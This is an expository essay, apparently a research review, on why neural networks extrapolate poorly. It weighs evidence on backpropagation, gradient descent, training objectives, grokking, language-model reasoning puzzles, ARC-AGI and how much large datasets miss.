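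Backpropagation only computes derivatives, and there are other ways to compute them. One is to change each weight slightly and measure the change in the loss. In the one-weight model, raising w from 1 to 1.001 lowers the loss from 16 to about 15.984. Dividing the fall of 0.016 by the rise of 0.001 gives a slope of about −16, the same as backpropagation gives. Gradient descent would take the same steps with either method and reach the same weights, so the network would make the same errors outside the training data. Changing the weights one at a time requires a separate run of the network for every weight, while backpropagation finds all the slopes with roughly the computation of a few runs.

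Gradient descent, which updates the weights using the gradients that backpropagation computes, is a more plausible cause than backpropagation, but it can't be responsible for all of the poor extrapolation. One can solve the formula for an infinitely wide ReLU network directly as a set of linear equations, without gradient descent, and the solution still extrapolates in straight lines.

Gradient descent influences which of the many functions that fit the data the network learns, and how the network computes that function internally.

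### Two networks that draw the same skull

The best-known evidence that gradient descent finds poor solutions comes from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures much as people breed dogs. A small neural network generated each picture by taking each pixel's coordinates and distance from the centre and returning that pixel's colour. The picture therefore shows the network's output at every pixel position, and one can draw the activity of each hidden unit in the same way.

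On the website Picbreeder, a visitor saw 15 pictures, each generated by a neural network, and picked one or more as parents. A program called NEAT then made altered copies of the parents' networks, with random changes to the weights and sometimes an extra unit or connection. Nobody computed a gradient, and the site set no target. Visitors could publish a picture for others to breed further, and together they bred thousands of pictures, including a skull, a butterfly and an apple.

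In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) used gradient descent to train a network to reproduce the same skull image. They rearranged the original network into regular layers without changing what it computes, replaced its weights with random ones, and trained it for 100,000 steps on all 65,536 pixels. The image it learned to produce looks just like the original.

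The two networks are very different internally. In the original, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and mostly persists, and separate units correspond to the outline, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. None of the copy's twelve layers before the output represents the two halves as mirror images.

Kumar and colleagues then varied one weight at a time. In the bred skull, one weight opened and closed the mouth and another made the skull wink. In the bred apple, a single weight swung the stem. In the trained copy of the skull, changing any weight produced meaningless distortions.

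They call the copy's organisation a fractured entangled representation. "Fractured" means that the network stores one regularity, such as symmetry, in several unconnected pieces. "Entangled" means that changing one feature also changes others that should be independent. They also considered whether the copy had a tidy representation spread across many units. The copy looked only slightly more orderly when they examined combinations of units instead of single ones, and changing several weights together in random directions still spoiled the skull. Networks with only ReLU units had the same fault.

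They worry about generalisation where examples are scarce and a network has to apply a rule it learned elsewhere. If it has stored the rule as separate copies, each tied to its own context, the new case may not trigger any of them. They mention that the language model GPT-3 correctly added three pencils, two pens and four erasers, but in all three trials gave ten as the total of three chickens, two ducks and four geese.

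### How internal organisation could affect generalisation

Two networks small enough to work out by hand show how this might happen. Network A computes k × (ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)), and network B computes p × ReLU(x) + q × ReLU(−x). With k, p and q all equal to 1, both compute |x| exactly. Suppose we then fine-tune only k, p and q on positive inputs, with 1.1x as the new target.

In network A, gradient descent raises k to 1.1, and the output for −2 becomes 2.2. In network B, it raises p to 1.1, but ReLU(−x) is zero for every positive input, so the slope for q is zero and the output for −2 stays at 2. Both networks use the same data, loss and method of computing slopes, but they generalise differently.

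Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, compared hand-built networks for |x| with networks trained from scratch. They repeatedly fine-tuned both on positive inputs, towards a new slope and back to the old one, then checked the negative inputs. The hand-built networks kept the original function much better, and bred picture networks did too in a similar test. Training fresh networks to imitate the tidy representations also reduced forgetting, so gradient descent can benefit from such representations if something steers training towards them. But a large jump in the slope could break even a hand-built network's symmetry.

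Most ReLU networks trained on |x| reportedly fail to continue it in any systematic way outside the training interval. But Rocha and colleagues saw one continue it with essentially no error, so the outcome probably depends on the network's size and the details of training.

A network with a tidy representation can still extrapolate incorrectly. Network A does better than B only if the true function stays symmetric outside the training interval. Lehman and Stanley point out that between −1 and 1, |x| is identical to a triangle wave, which repeats forever. At x = 2, |x| is 2 but the triangle wave is 0. A network could represent either function neatly, and data from the interval fit both equally well.

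### Limits of the skull experiment

The skull experiment did not test generalisation to new inputs. The copy was trained on every pixel of the picture, so no pixels were held out to test it. Varying a weight shows what similar networks would produce, which matters for further learning, but it does not show how one network responds to an unfamiliar input.

The comparison also favours Picbreeder. Its program made each new generation by randomly changing weights, and visitors chose the results they liked. A network whose image was ruined by small changes would have had few appealing descendants. Breeding therefore selected for much the same property that varying one weight measures, while gradient descent was used only to match the pixels. People also like symmetry, and visitors had chosen symmetrical images long before the skull appeared.

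The networks were also tiny. Kenneth Stanley, who worked on both studies, acknowledged in an interview on The Jim Rutt Show (*Transcript of EP 316*) that they had dozens to hundreds of connections, while a language model has billions. He also said that nobody had a good general measure of fracture and that the evidence from large models was indirect.

As part of that evidence, Kumar and colleagues asked GPT-4o for a picture of an ape holding up a hand with an extra thumb. It failed all three times, but succeeded every time with a man. They infer that the model can add a thumb but can't apply the procedure to apes. This is possible, but the model may have been trained on more pictures of human hands, including unusual ones, and an ape's hand may be harder to draw. Similarly, GPT-4's correct answers when adding up the chickens don't show whether it had learned a unified way to do arithmetic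 or only covered more cases.

### Changing the objective or the wiring

Kumar and colleagues expect fracture from methods other than gradient descent too, when those methods aim at a single fixed target. They cite a 2011 experiment in which Woolley and Stanley used NEAT, the algorithm behind Picbreeder, to reproduce Picbreeder pictures as explicit targets, without visitors to guide it. NEAT doesn't use gradients, yet the resulting networks had many more units and connections than the originals. This suggests that the objective matters more than the learning rule. But larger size is only weak evidence of fracture, and the experiment also removed the human visitors, so the fixed target may not be what made the networks larger.

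*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) gives a theoretical reason to suspect the training objective. Two representations can give the same predictions for everything observed but different predictions for an intervention in the process that generated the data. A loss that measures only errors on the observations can't distinguish them.

A more direct test is to change the objective and keep gradient descent. Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, a team that includes Lehman and Stanley, added a second network that tries to compress the first network's internal activity through a narrow bottleneck and then reconstruct it. The first network trains on

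total loss = error on the task + λ × error in the reconstruction,

where λ sets the weight of the second term. Regular patterns are easier to compress, so this loss rewards a network for fitting the data in a regular way. The second network learns mainly from the activity that it already reconstructs well, which stops it from adapting to the irregular parts.

Some networks trained with this loss to draw the Picbreeder butterfly developed hidden units that were much more symmetrical than usual. Backpropagation still computed all the slopes. But the improvement depended on the random starting weights, and the networks that improved drew the butterfly's small body slightly less accurately.

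The network's wiring also matters. Kumar and colleagues had run gradient descent three times on the skull network's original sparse wiring, and every run got stuck before reproducing the picture. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (Do, Shah and colleagues, 2026) reports more success from keeping that wiring in a layered network and retraining the other weights. Many hidden units became symmetrical, but the network was still only partly factored.

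Do and colleagues also started from a dense network, removed units that nearly duplicated others, retrained it and repeated. This cut one network from 5,477 weights to 343 and left a more orderly set of units. To score such networks, they changed each weight slightly and asked a vision-language model whether the network's picture still showed the same object. Networks cut to the same number of weights by three standard methods scored zero, so sparsity alone was not enough. The number of layers also had to suit the picture. The score is a rough guide, because a weight that hardly affects the picture passes even if it does nothing useful.

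### Grokking and modular addition

The strongest evidence that backpropagation is not the cause is that networks trained with it sometimes discover a general algorithm. The clearest cases come from modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as on a 12-hour clock, where 9 + 5 = 2.

In 2022 Power and colleagues reported that small transformers trained on such problems first memorise the training examples and only much later begin to solve the rest. They called this delayed generalisation grokking. Sheppard and colleagues show a typical case, in which a network trained on half of the 9,312 possible problems in division modulo 97. It got at least 99% of the training problems right within 1,000 steps, but its accuracy on the other half stayed near zero for tens of thousands of steps and reached 99% only after about 79,000.

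Nanda and colleagues (2023) worked out what a small transformer had learned when it grokked addition modulo 113. The network has to compute the remainder when a + b is divided by 113, and it does this by placing numbers on circles.

1. It turns each number a into the pair cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113 for some whole number k. This is a position on a circle, and adding 113 to a would return to the same place.
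2. It combines the two inputs by multiplication, using the identities cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb). This adds the two angles.
3. It gives each possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 only when c is the right answer.
4. It repeats this for a few values of k and adds up the scores.

For example, 100 + 50 = 150, which wraps around to 37. With c = 37, a + b − c is 113, a whole number of turns, so the cosine is 1 for every k. With a single k, the best wrong answer would score 0.998, so close that a small error could change which answer scores highest. But a wrong answer that scores close to 1 for one k usually scores much lower for another, so the sum clearly separates the right answer from the wrong ones. The network's multiplications are only approximate, but small errors then do no harm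 because only the highest score counts.

The network learned these identities through gradient descent, without having them built in, and they work for pairs of numbers that never occurred together in training. Backpropagation can therefore produce more than memorised cases or a collection of local rules.

The algorithm works only for numbers in its table. The network treats each number as a separate symbol with its own adjustable vector. If the number 60 had been missing from every training example, no example would have moved its vector to the right place on the circles, and the network would have had no basis for computing 60 + 5. It has no symbol for 200. It also can't do ordinary addition, or addition modulo 114, without further training. The task requires compositional generalisation, but only to new pairs of familiar numbers, drawn at random from the same table as the training pairs.

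Grokking also depends heavily on the objective. Weight decay, a common addition to training, shrinks all the weights a little at every step. Sheppard and colleagues measured how many steps the division network needed to reach 99% accuracy on the held-out problems.

| Addition to training | Median steps | Runs that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,255,000 | 8 of 8 |
| Weight decay | 98,000 | 8 of 8 |
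| Best version of the compression loss | 11,000 | 6 of 8 |
| Both | 8,000 | 8 of 8 |

Every run used the same architecture and data, and computed gradients by backpropagation. Changing which solutions training favoured was enough to make the network generalise over a hundred times sooner. Some versions of the compression loss did much worse, and one succeeded in only one of eight runs without weight decay.

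Power and colleagues found that grokking takes exponentially more training steps as the training set shrinks. The division network trained on half of all possible problems, a far larger share than most real tasks offer.

Large training sets don't guarantee a unified algorithm either. Kumar and colleagues cite a transformer that learned the board game Othello from a huge number of move sequences. It kept track of the board, but partly through narrow rules, including one that applied only when a player had just moved to A4 and both B4 and C4 were occupied.

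### Other ways to learn

Predictive coding is an alternative to backpropagation that came from theories of the brain. Backpropagation leaves the activity of the hidden units as it is and computes how to change the weights. In a predictive-coding network, that activity first settles at values that fit both the input and the desired output, and then the weights change to match. Song and colleagues (2024) called this order prospective configuration. Their example is a bear that sees a river and expects to hear water and smell salmon. If the bear injures its ear and hears nothing, it should stop expecting the sound but still expect the smell.

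Suppose one hidden unit, h = w × input, produces both predictions, with sound = a × h and smell = b × h. The input and all three weights are 1. The bear observes a sound of 0 and a smell of 1. Backpropagation computes equal slopes for a and w, so gradient descent lowers both, and lowering w also lowers the predicted smell. A step that lowers the predicted sound from 1 to 0.85 lowers the predicted smell from 1 to 0.92.

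In the predictive-coding version, h first settles where

(h − 1)² + (0 − h)² + (1 − h)²

is smallest, which is at h = 2/3. The weights then take a small step towards fitting this value. Both a and w fall, but b rises slightly to protect the smell. By the time the predicted sound is down to 0.85, the predicted smell has fallen only to 0.97.

Song and colleagues reported that small networks trained in this way outperformed those trained by backpropagation when examples arrived one at a time, when data were scarce and when tasks were learned one after another. These results show more efficient learning and less forgetting, but not better extrapolation. There is reason to doubt that ReLU networks would extrapolate better, because their output along any straight line is still linear beyond the last change in slope, whichever rule set the weights.

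Evolution has produced the tidiest representations, but only in Picbreeder, where the networks were tiny and people chose the parents. In the interview with Stanley, the host Jim Rutt recalled work in which evolution trained fairly large networks about as well as gradient descent, or slightly worse, on some problems. This comparison of performance gives little evidence about extrapolation.

Program search succeeded on sin(x² + y²) because sine was among its building blocks. This advantage came from what it could express, which is closer to a difference in architecture than in learning rule. The same explanation may not apply to its record on the ARC-AGI puzzles.

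None of these methods has produced a general language model or image generator as good as the best ones trained by backpropagation. Stanley himself described gradient descent as practically the only method used for large models. Part of the reason must be the computation required, since each trial of a random change to the weights gives one score, while backpropagation gives a slope for every weight. A learning rule that generalised better but learned far more slowly might never get a fair test on large models.

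### Dividing the blame

The evidence suggests that gradient descent is partly responsible, but it does not implicate backpropagation as a way of computing derivatives. Gradient descent produced a disorderly network for the skull image when an orderly one was possible. How much it contributes is unclear, because it found more orderly networks when the loss or the wiring favoured them, and evolution produced bloated networks when given a fixed target.

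The case against the usual training objectives is stronger than the case against backpropagation, because they measure how well a network fits the examples but not how it does so. Changing the objective has produced tidier networks and much faster grokking, though nobody has shown that it improves extrapolation in large models.

Architecture and data are mostly responsible for the plain failures of extrapolation. On the sine wave, periodic inputs or broad prior training removed most of the error, even though all the networks were trained by backpropagation. But the data can fit more than one function, as they do with |x| and the triangle wave, and then even a perfect learner has to choose between them. There is little reason to expect that replacing backpropagation would improve extrapolation if the units, loss and examples stayed the same.

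## Language models on tasks unlike their training data

In modular arithmetic, researchers can list every possible problem and choose which ones to leave out of training. Outsiders can't do this for a commercial language model, which is trained on a vast amount of mostly undisclosed text. If the model answers a hard question correctly, it may have worked out the answer or reproduced it from its training data. Critics can say that an easy question it gets wrong lay outside that data, but they usually can't check.

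Searching the training text for a question wouldn't fully establish whether it is new to the model, even if the text were public, because a model can also learn from a translation or from the same puzzle with different characters. Researchers therefore have to create the novelty themselves by training a model on data they control, altering problems that models already solve, or inventing new kinds of task. Training on controlled data gives the clearest results, but the models are the least realistic.

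### A game with letters

A chain of thought is text that a model writes before its answer, usually with intermediate steps. Zhao, Tan and colleagues trained models from scratch on a game with strings of letters to test whether these steps follow a general rule (*Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, 2025).

The game has two operations. Rotation moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. Shift moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. Each problem applies two operations in turn. For "rotate, then shift", the model has to write NCCYR as the intermediate step and CCYRN as the answer.

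The models got every step and every answer exactly right on combinations of two operations that appeared in training. When both operations were familiar but the combination was new, they got only 0.01% of problems completely right. When one of the operations was missing from training, they got none completely right.

| Combinations in training | Test | Steps right | Answers right |
|---|---|---|---|
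| Rotate–rotate, rotate–shift, shift–rotate | Shift–shift | 100% | 0.01% |
| Rotate–shift, shift–rotate, shift–shift | Rotate–rotate | 100% | 0.01% |
| Rotate–shift | Shift–rotate | 0% | 100% |
| Shift–rotate | Rotate–shift | 0% | 100% |

Rotating and shifting give the same result in either order. A model that had learned one order therefore reached the right answer when the problem required the other, but it wrote the wrong steps, which counted as a complete failure under the strict score. When the problem repeated one operation, the models wrote the right steps but the wrong answer. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the models imitate the most similar combination from training.

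Small changes to the strings also caused failures. Models trained on strings of four letters failed on strings of three or five, and tended to add or drop letters to make four. A single meaningless symbol in the problem lowered accuracy too. But models quickly learned a new combination when further training included a tiny share of examples of it.

The paper also proves a standard upper bound on test loss, which includes a term for the distance between the training and test distributions. If the test contains only combinations that were absent from training, that term alone is twice the largest possible loss. The bound is then uninformative, and the paper's argument depends on its experiments.

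The first test in the table has the same form as the glove problem, with three of four combinations in training and the fourth held out. A model trained on only three combinations can learn them as three unrelated tasks, so training does little to make it treat the operations as separate parts. Bingyi Kang's video models handled new combinations better after more varied training. The letter game therefore shows that training with very little variety does not produce a general rule, but it does not show that more varied training would also fail.

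In *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, the blogger Sean Goedecke makes three other objections. The model he discusses had only about 600,000 weights, which he considers too few for reasoning. He also says the game tests computation rather than reasoning, because it never requires a model to detect a mistake and try another approach. His third objection is that the paper doesn't compare the models with people, who also reason badly outside their own fields.

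The current version of the paper partly answers the objection about size by reporting similar results for models with up to 3 billion weights trained from scratch, and for two existing language models, with 8 and 14 billion weights, fine-tuned on the game. Still, a model with 3 billion weights that has only seen this game is large, but its training data covers a very narrow domain. Narrow fine-tuning can also have much broader effects on a model with rich prior training, as emergent misalignment showed.

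Goedecke's point about computation seems stronger, because changing course is much of the work of today's reasoning models, which are language models trained to write long chains of thought. Comparing the models with people probably wouldn't make them look much better, since most adults who understood both operations could presumably do one of them twice.

### Familiar problems with small changes

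*GSM-Symbolic* (2024) altered school arithmetic problems by changing details such as names and numbers, or by adding irrelevant remarks. Language models often did worse after such changes. If a model can solve a problem about 5 apples but not the same problem about 6, we suspect that it has memorised the answer. These results come from an earlier generation of models, and most of the debate since then has been about puzzles.

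*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025), a study from Apple, used four puzzles that can be made larger without changing their rules. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. In another, River Crossing, pairs of people must cross a river in a small boat, with restrictions on who may be left with whom.

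"The Illusion of Thinking" (2025) tested reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, on puzzles of increasing size. Each model's accuracy fell to almost zero once a puzzle passed a certain size. Around that size, the models also began to write shorter chains of thought, although they were well below their output length limits. Giving them the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi did not help.

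The number of moves a puzzle required didn't predict whether a model would fail. Claude 3.7 Sonnet nearly always solved the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, so the models had seen few of them. We would expect this pattern from a system that relies on familiar examples, but the researchers could not inspect the training data to check.

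*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written largely by the language model Claude Opus, found a serious mistake in the study. The study marked models wrong for not solving River Crossing with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, which is impossible. The failure with three pairs still counts, because that puzzle has a solution.

Lawsen also argues that the models failed because of the length of the answer. Each Tower of Hanoi move takes about ten tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes. A limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for the full list of moves for twelve disks, which takes about 41,000, but not for thirteen, which takes about 82,000. But the models began to fail at around eight disks, where the full list takes only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen acknowledges this, and argues that models cut the list short even when it would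 fit, sometimes with a remark about keeping it brief.

Lawsen also asked four models for a short program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, and reports very high accuracy in a small number of trials. The models could therefore produce the general rule, but they may have recalled it, since the program is a standard textbook exercise. Writing a rule is also different from carrying it out. Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, likewise attribute the apparent sudden drop in accuracy to the experimental set-up.

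In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested both objections on Gemini 2.5 Pro. For the Tower of Hanoi, they asked for only a few moves at a time so that no reply had to be long. The model still began to fail at around eight disks. Two copies working together did worse, often moving disks back and forth without making progress.

When tested only on River Crossing puzzles that have a solution, the model reliably solved cases with 100 pairs and a boat that holds four. It struggled most with four or five pairs and a boat that holds three, where very few sequences of moves are safe. So the collapse on River Crossing came largely from the choice of puzzles, but output length doesn't explain the collapse on the Tower of Hanoi.

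### How small errors add up

A model can have the right plan and still make mistakes carrying it out. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that such mistakes explain the failures on long puzzles. If a model gets each step right with probability p and never corrects a mistake, it gets all t steps right with probability pᵗ. The table applies this formula to the Tower of Hanoi.

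| Disks | Moves | Success at 99% per move | Success at 99.9% per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 6 | 63 | 53% | 94% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 9 | 511 | 0.6% | 60% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |

Someone who followed the correct rule for the Tower of Hanoi with 99% reliability at each move would appear to collapse between six and eight disks. Cutting the error rate from 1% to 0.1% raises the number of moves that a model completes without error half the time from 69 to 693. A sudden collapse is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks a general rule.

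In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested models including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview on nine puzzles. They report that accuracy dropped sharply beyond a certain difficulty, often by more than 50%. They take the sharp drop as a sign of pattern matching because they assume that a model with a real algorithm would get worse gradually. But the formula they use, pᵗ, gives a sharp drop even if the model uses the right algorithm and has a small, constant error rate at each step. Their finding that improvement on one kind of puzzle did not carry over to others is better evidence of pattern matching.

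Sinha and colleagues tested how well models could carry out a plan when they didn't have to make one. They gave the models a dictionary that matched words to numbers. At each turn they named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. Almost every model got the first step right. But without a chain of thought, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made an error in more than half the tasks by the fifteenth turn.

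The error rate also rose as the task went on. When the researchers put wrong totals into the record of earlier turns, the models made more mistakes on later turns. Language models are trained to continue a text in a likely way, and a text full of mistakes makes another mistake more likely. A model's own errors become part of its input, so they can make that input less like its training data.

Reasoning models did not have this problem and completed many more steps in a single turn. Without a chain of thought, DeepSeek-V3 failed at even four steps, while DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model built from it, completed over 100. Claude 4 Sonnet completed 432 and GPT-5 more than 2,100.

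*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. To have even a 50% chance of finishing without a mistake, a system must make fewer than about one error per 1.5 million moves. This system split the task into tiny steps and caught errors at each step by voting among several answers. Much of its reliability therefore came from splitting the task and voting, rather than from the model itself. The system was also given the rule for choosing moves at the start, so the result shows that it could follow a known strategy accurately but not that it could discover one.

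It is unclear whether the newest models still fail as Apple reported. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI blames a quirk in the training of older models and says that his company's models from GPT-5.5 onwards don't have the problem. He also says that it would be interesting to revisit the results. Utsho and colleagues did not test any of these later models.

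### Puzzles designed to be new

François Chollet, who proposed the manifold account of interpolation, created the ARC-AGI puzzles to test how well people and machines handle tasks they have not practised. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of "before" and "after" coloured grids. The solver must then produce the exact "after" grid for a new "before" grid.

Suppose the "before" grids contain grey shapes with holes in them. In the "after" grids, every shape with one hole has turned blue and every shape with two holes has turned red. The new grid contains different shapes in different places. The solver has to work out that the number of holes determines the colour, and that size and position don't matter. The next puzzle has a different rule, so remembering this one helps little, although ideas such as counting and symmetry recur.

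OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 3.0% on the second version, ARC-AGI-2, in May 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI reported a score of 95.0% for its new model, GPT-6 Astra.

The third version, ARC-AGI-3, came out in March 2026 and consists of small games without instructions. The player must experiment to learn what the controls do and what counts as winning. People can solve every game. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, the best model at release scored 0.50%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September.

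Astra's score depends heavily on the harness, the software that connects a model to the game and manages its memory. The foundation obtained 62.7% with its standard harness, which is the same for all companies' models. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9% with a harness that used memory-management features designed by OpenAI. The network's weights were the same in both tests, so many of the failures with the standard harness must have come from how the system kept track of the game.

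These gains are hard to reconcile with the view that networks trained by backpropagation can't cope with new puzzles. But the scores at release support a weaker version of that view, because skill at one kind of unfamiliar task did not carry over to another until developers had worked on it for some months. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98% on the first version of ARC-AGI but only 0.37% on ARC-AGI-3 when the games first appeared.

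A model can also get the right answer by using the wrong rule. Research by Melanie Mitchell's group at the Santa Fe Institute, described in Quanta Magazine, found that reasoning models could solve analogy-like visual puzzles with "surface-level 'shortcuts'". In the puzzle with holes, a model might notice that every red shape in the examples was also wider than every blue one. It would get the new grid right if the same happened to be true there.

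### Proposing answers and checking them

Several changes may have produced the gains on ARC-AGI. Developers now train models by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, let them write long chains of thought, and use software to test their proposed solutions. Developers can also train models on similar puzzles. Companies disclose too little for outsiders to tell how much each of these contributed.

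When a network produces an answer in one pass, that answer depends entirely on how the fitted function continues away from the training examples. A system that proposes a rule and tests it on the example grids can also use the result to accept or reject the rule. The test works equally well for strange and familiar rules, so a wrong guess wastes only time.

Suppose each proposal has a probability q of being right, independently of the others. The probability that at least one of k proposals is right is

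1 − (1 − q)ᵏ.

If the network has a q = 1% chance of answering correctly on each attempt, a system that makes 500 attempts and uses a perfect check to pick out a correct answer will succeed 99.3% of the time. If q is one in a billion, 500 attempts raise the chance of success to only about one in two million. The network's inductive bias therefore still limits which answers the system can reach in practice.

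Two rules may agree on every example grid and differ on the new one, just as |x| and the triangle wave agree between −1 and 1. The check can't distinguish such rules, so the answer again depends on which one the network generates first.

A reasoning model can do some of this within a single chain of thought by writing down a rule, applying it to the first pair of grids, and trying another rule if the result doesn't match. Each step may closely resemble something in training even if the whole sequence is new. The model could then reach an answer far from its training data through a series of short interpolations, provided that the checks stop errors from building up.

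Reinforcement learning changes the proposals themselves by raising q for problems like those the model has already solved. The model then learns from solutions that no person wrote, much as AlphaZero learned from its own games. So even if the model stays close to its training data, that data is no longer limited to what people have written.

This kind of training works best where answers are easy to check reliably, as with formal proofs and computer code, which either runs or doesn't. It is much harder to apply to tasks such as judging whether a business plan is sensible.

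Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, suggests in the Quanta article that reasoning models perform "approximate retrieval", which he places between pattern matching and reasoning but closer to pattern matching. On this view, a chain of thought helps mainly by making a suitable answer easier to retrieve, much as mumbling can jog a person's memory.

His laboratory found that replacing correct chains of thought with wrong or irrelevant ones did not harm a model's performance on a formal reasoning task. Researchers at New York University had earlier found that strings of dots could work in place of a readable chain. These results are good evidence that a chain of thought doesn't always accurately describe how the model reached its answer. They don't show that the model retrieved the answer, because extra tokens also give a network more computation, whatever they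 contain.

The critics' case would be strongest if the gain came from training on similar puzzles. A developer could generate huge numbers of grid puzzles and train a model on them, an example of what lsusr calls widening the interpolation zone. Keeping the test puzzles secret prevents a model from memorising their answers, but doesn't prevent it from being trained on puzzles of the same type. If such training explains most of the gain, the scores are weaker evidence of how the models would do on a kind of task that nobody had prepared them for.

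### Open problems in mathematics

A model can't have memorised the answer to a problem that nobody has solved. In May 2026, according to the Quanta article, a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved the unit distance problem in a single attempt. Paul Erdős posed this problem in 1946, and it concerns how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart.

Bubeck said that the model did not use Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. If so, the result is more impressive than one from a system that searches with the help of an external checker. However, OpenAI published only a rewritten summary of the model's chain of thought, so other researchers can check the proof but can't see exactly how the model found it.

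Google DeepMind and the mathematician Terence Tao have also used AI to rediscover or improve solutions to 67 problems in several areas of mathematics. This is weaker evidence of novelty, since rediscovering a known solution could involve retrieval.

The unit distance result shows that language models can do more than repeat what they have read, but they may still only be combining it. A new proof may consist entirely of known techniques, as many proofs by human mathematicians do. We also hear about the problems a model solves far more often than those it doesn't, so such results show what is possible but are weak evidence of the success rate.

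### The transistor test

lsusr proposes a stricter test with a prediction about whether a model trained only on pre-1930 texts could invent the transistor. The transistor was invented in 1947, but Schrödinger published his equation for quantum mechanics in 1926, so lsusr reasons that the rest is a matter of logic and mathematics. The experimenters may give the model the correct values of the physical constants and as much computing power as they like.

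This is a better test than most because lsusr said in advance what result would refute the claim. It can't be run on today's commercial models, because their training data includes a great deal about transistors. It requires a model trained only on old text, and far less of that exists than a modern model is normally trained on. If the model failed, the cause might be too little data rather than an inability to extrapolate. Researchers could partly control for this by also testing the model on problems of similar difficulty whose solutions do appear in the old text.

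A success could also mislead, because the training text might already contain the idea. As lsusr notes, one type of transistor was proposed in 1926, so the experimenters would have to remove every description of it before training. If a model then designed a transistor, it would have gone well beyond its data, perhaps even by what Ord calls hyperpolation.

### Can anyone tell which kind of failure it was?

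Jeremy Howard, who said that language models type about 90% of his new code, made the sceptical case on his March 2026 podcast. He said that several times a day a model goes from being very clever to not understanding the most basic facts, and he takes this as a sign that he has left the training data. He thinks there are so many ways to combine existing material that people mistake combination for originality.

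Howard's main example was a compiler, a program that turns code into instructions a computer can run. Anthropic had Claude write one for the programming language C and presented it as original work because Claude had no access to the source code of existing compilers while writing it. Howard pointed out that the training data contained many copies of LLVM, a widely used set of compiler tools created by Chris Lattner. He said Claude's compiler repeats a design choice that Lattner now regrets and that nobody else makes.

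The copied mistake is good evidence that part of the compiler came from LLVM, but it doesn't show that all of it did. Howard made a similar point about recently solved Erdős problems, reporting mathematicians' view that the solutions combine closely related ideas. He spoke two months before the unit distance result, so his remark doesn't cover it.

LessWrong commenters objected that Howard's explanation, like the manifold account, may explain results only once they are known. If every recombination of existing text counts as training data, very little lies outside it. One commenter found missing context a more useful explanation, because Claude did much better after being told in detail about the problem and what had already been tried.

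Another reply draws on the geometry of high-dimensional data. Any real task resembles the training examples in some aspects but not in others. When a model fails, it is nearly impossible to tell whether it interpolated poorly in the familiar aspects or extrapolated poorly in the new ones. For example, language models have long been weak at spatial reasoning. They may have failed to extrapolate from text to physical space, failed to interpolate between the few descriptions of space in their training data, or had an unsuitable architecture.

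This reply is convincing for everyday use of commercial models, but it weakens confident claims on both sides. If we can't tell whether an unusual question resembles something in the training data, neither a wrong answer nor a correct one shows whether the model can extrapolate. The reply has less force against experiments such as the letter game, where the researchers know which combinations were missing. A useful compromise might be to test a model on the smallest possible departure from familiar material, such as a letter puzzle with the alphabet in a new order, and to write down beforehand how well it should do if it has learned the general rule.

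## The argument that the real world outgrows any training set

The critics' fourth premise is that models used in the real world will keep receiving inputs that lie outside their training data. Researchers can choose how far a letter puzzle departs from that data, but nobody can choose this for the situations a car encounters in city traffic. Some kinds of event have always happened but are so rare that nobody has recorded one, while others have never happened before. Collecting more data slowly helps with the rare events, but it doesn't help with new ones until they have occurred.

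### How much a large dataset misses

Suppose a company has recorded a million driving scenes and sorted them into types, and 20,000 of those types occur exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate is that about 2% of new scenes should be of types missing from the collection. This is because a new scene is in much the same position as a recorded scene removed at random, which has a 2% chance (20,000 in a million) of being the only one of its type.

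How fast more data shrinks this share depends on how quickly the types get rarer. Rank the types from most to least common, and suppose that among the rarer ones the type at rank r has frequency C·r^(−a), with a greater than 1. After N scenes, a type has probably turned up if its frequency is above 1/N, which is true up to about rank R = (CN)^(1/a). All the types beyond R together make up a share of about

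C · R^(−(a − 1)) / (a − 1).

Substituting for R shows that the unseen share shrinks in proportion to N^(−(1 − 1/a)).

| a | Data needed to halve the unseen share | Scenes needed to go from 2% to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 2,048 times as much | 2 billion |
| 1.25 | 32 times as much | 32 million |
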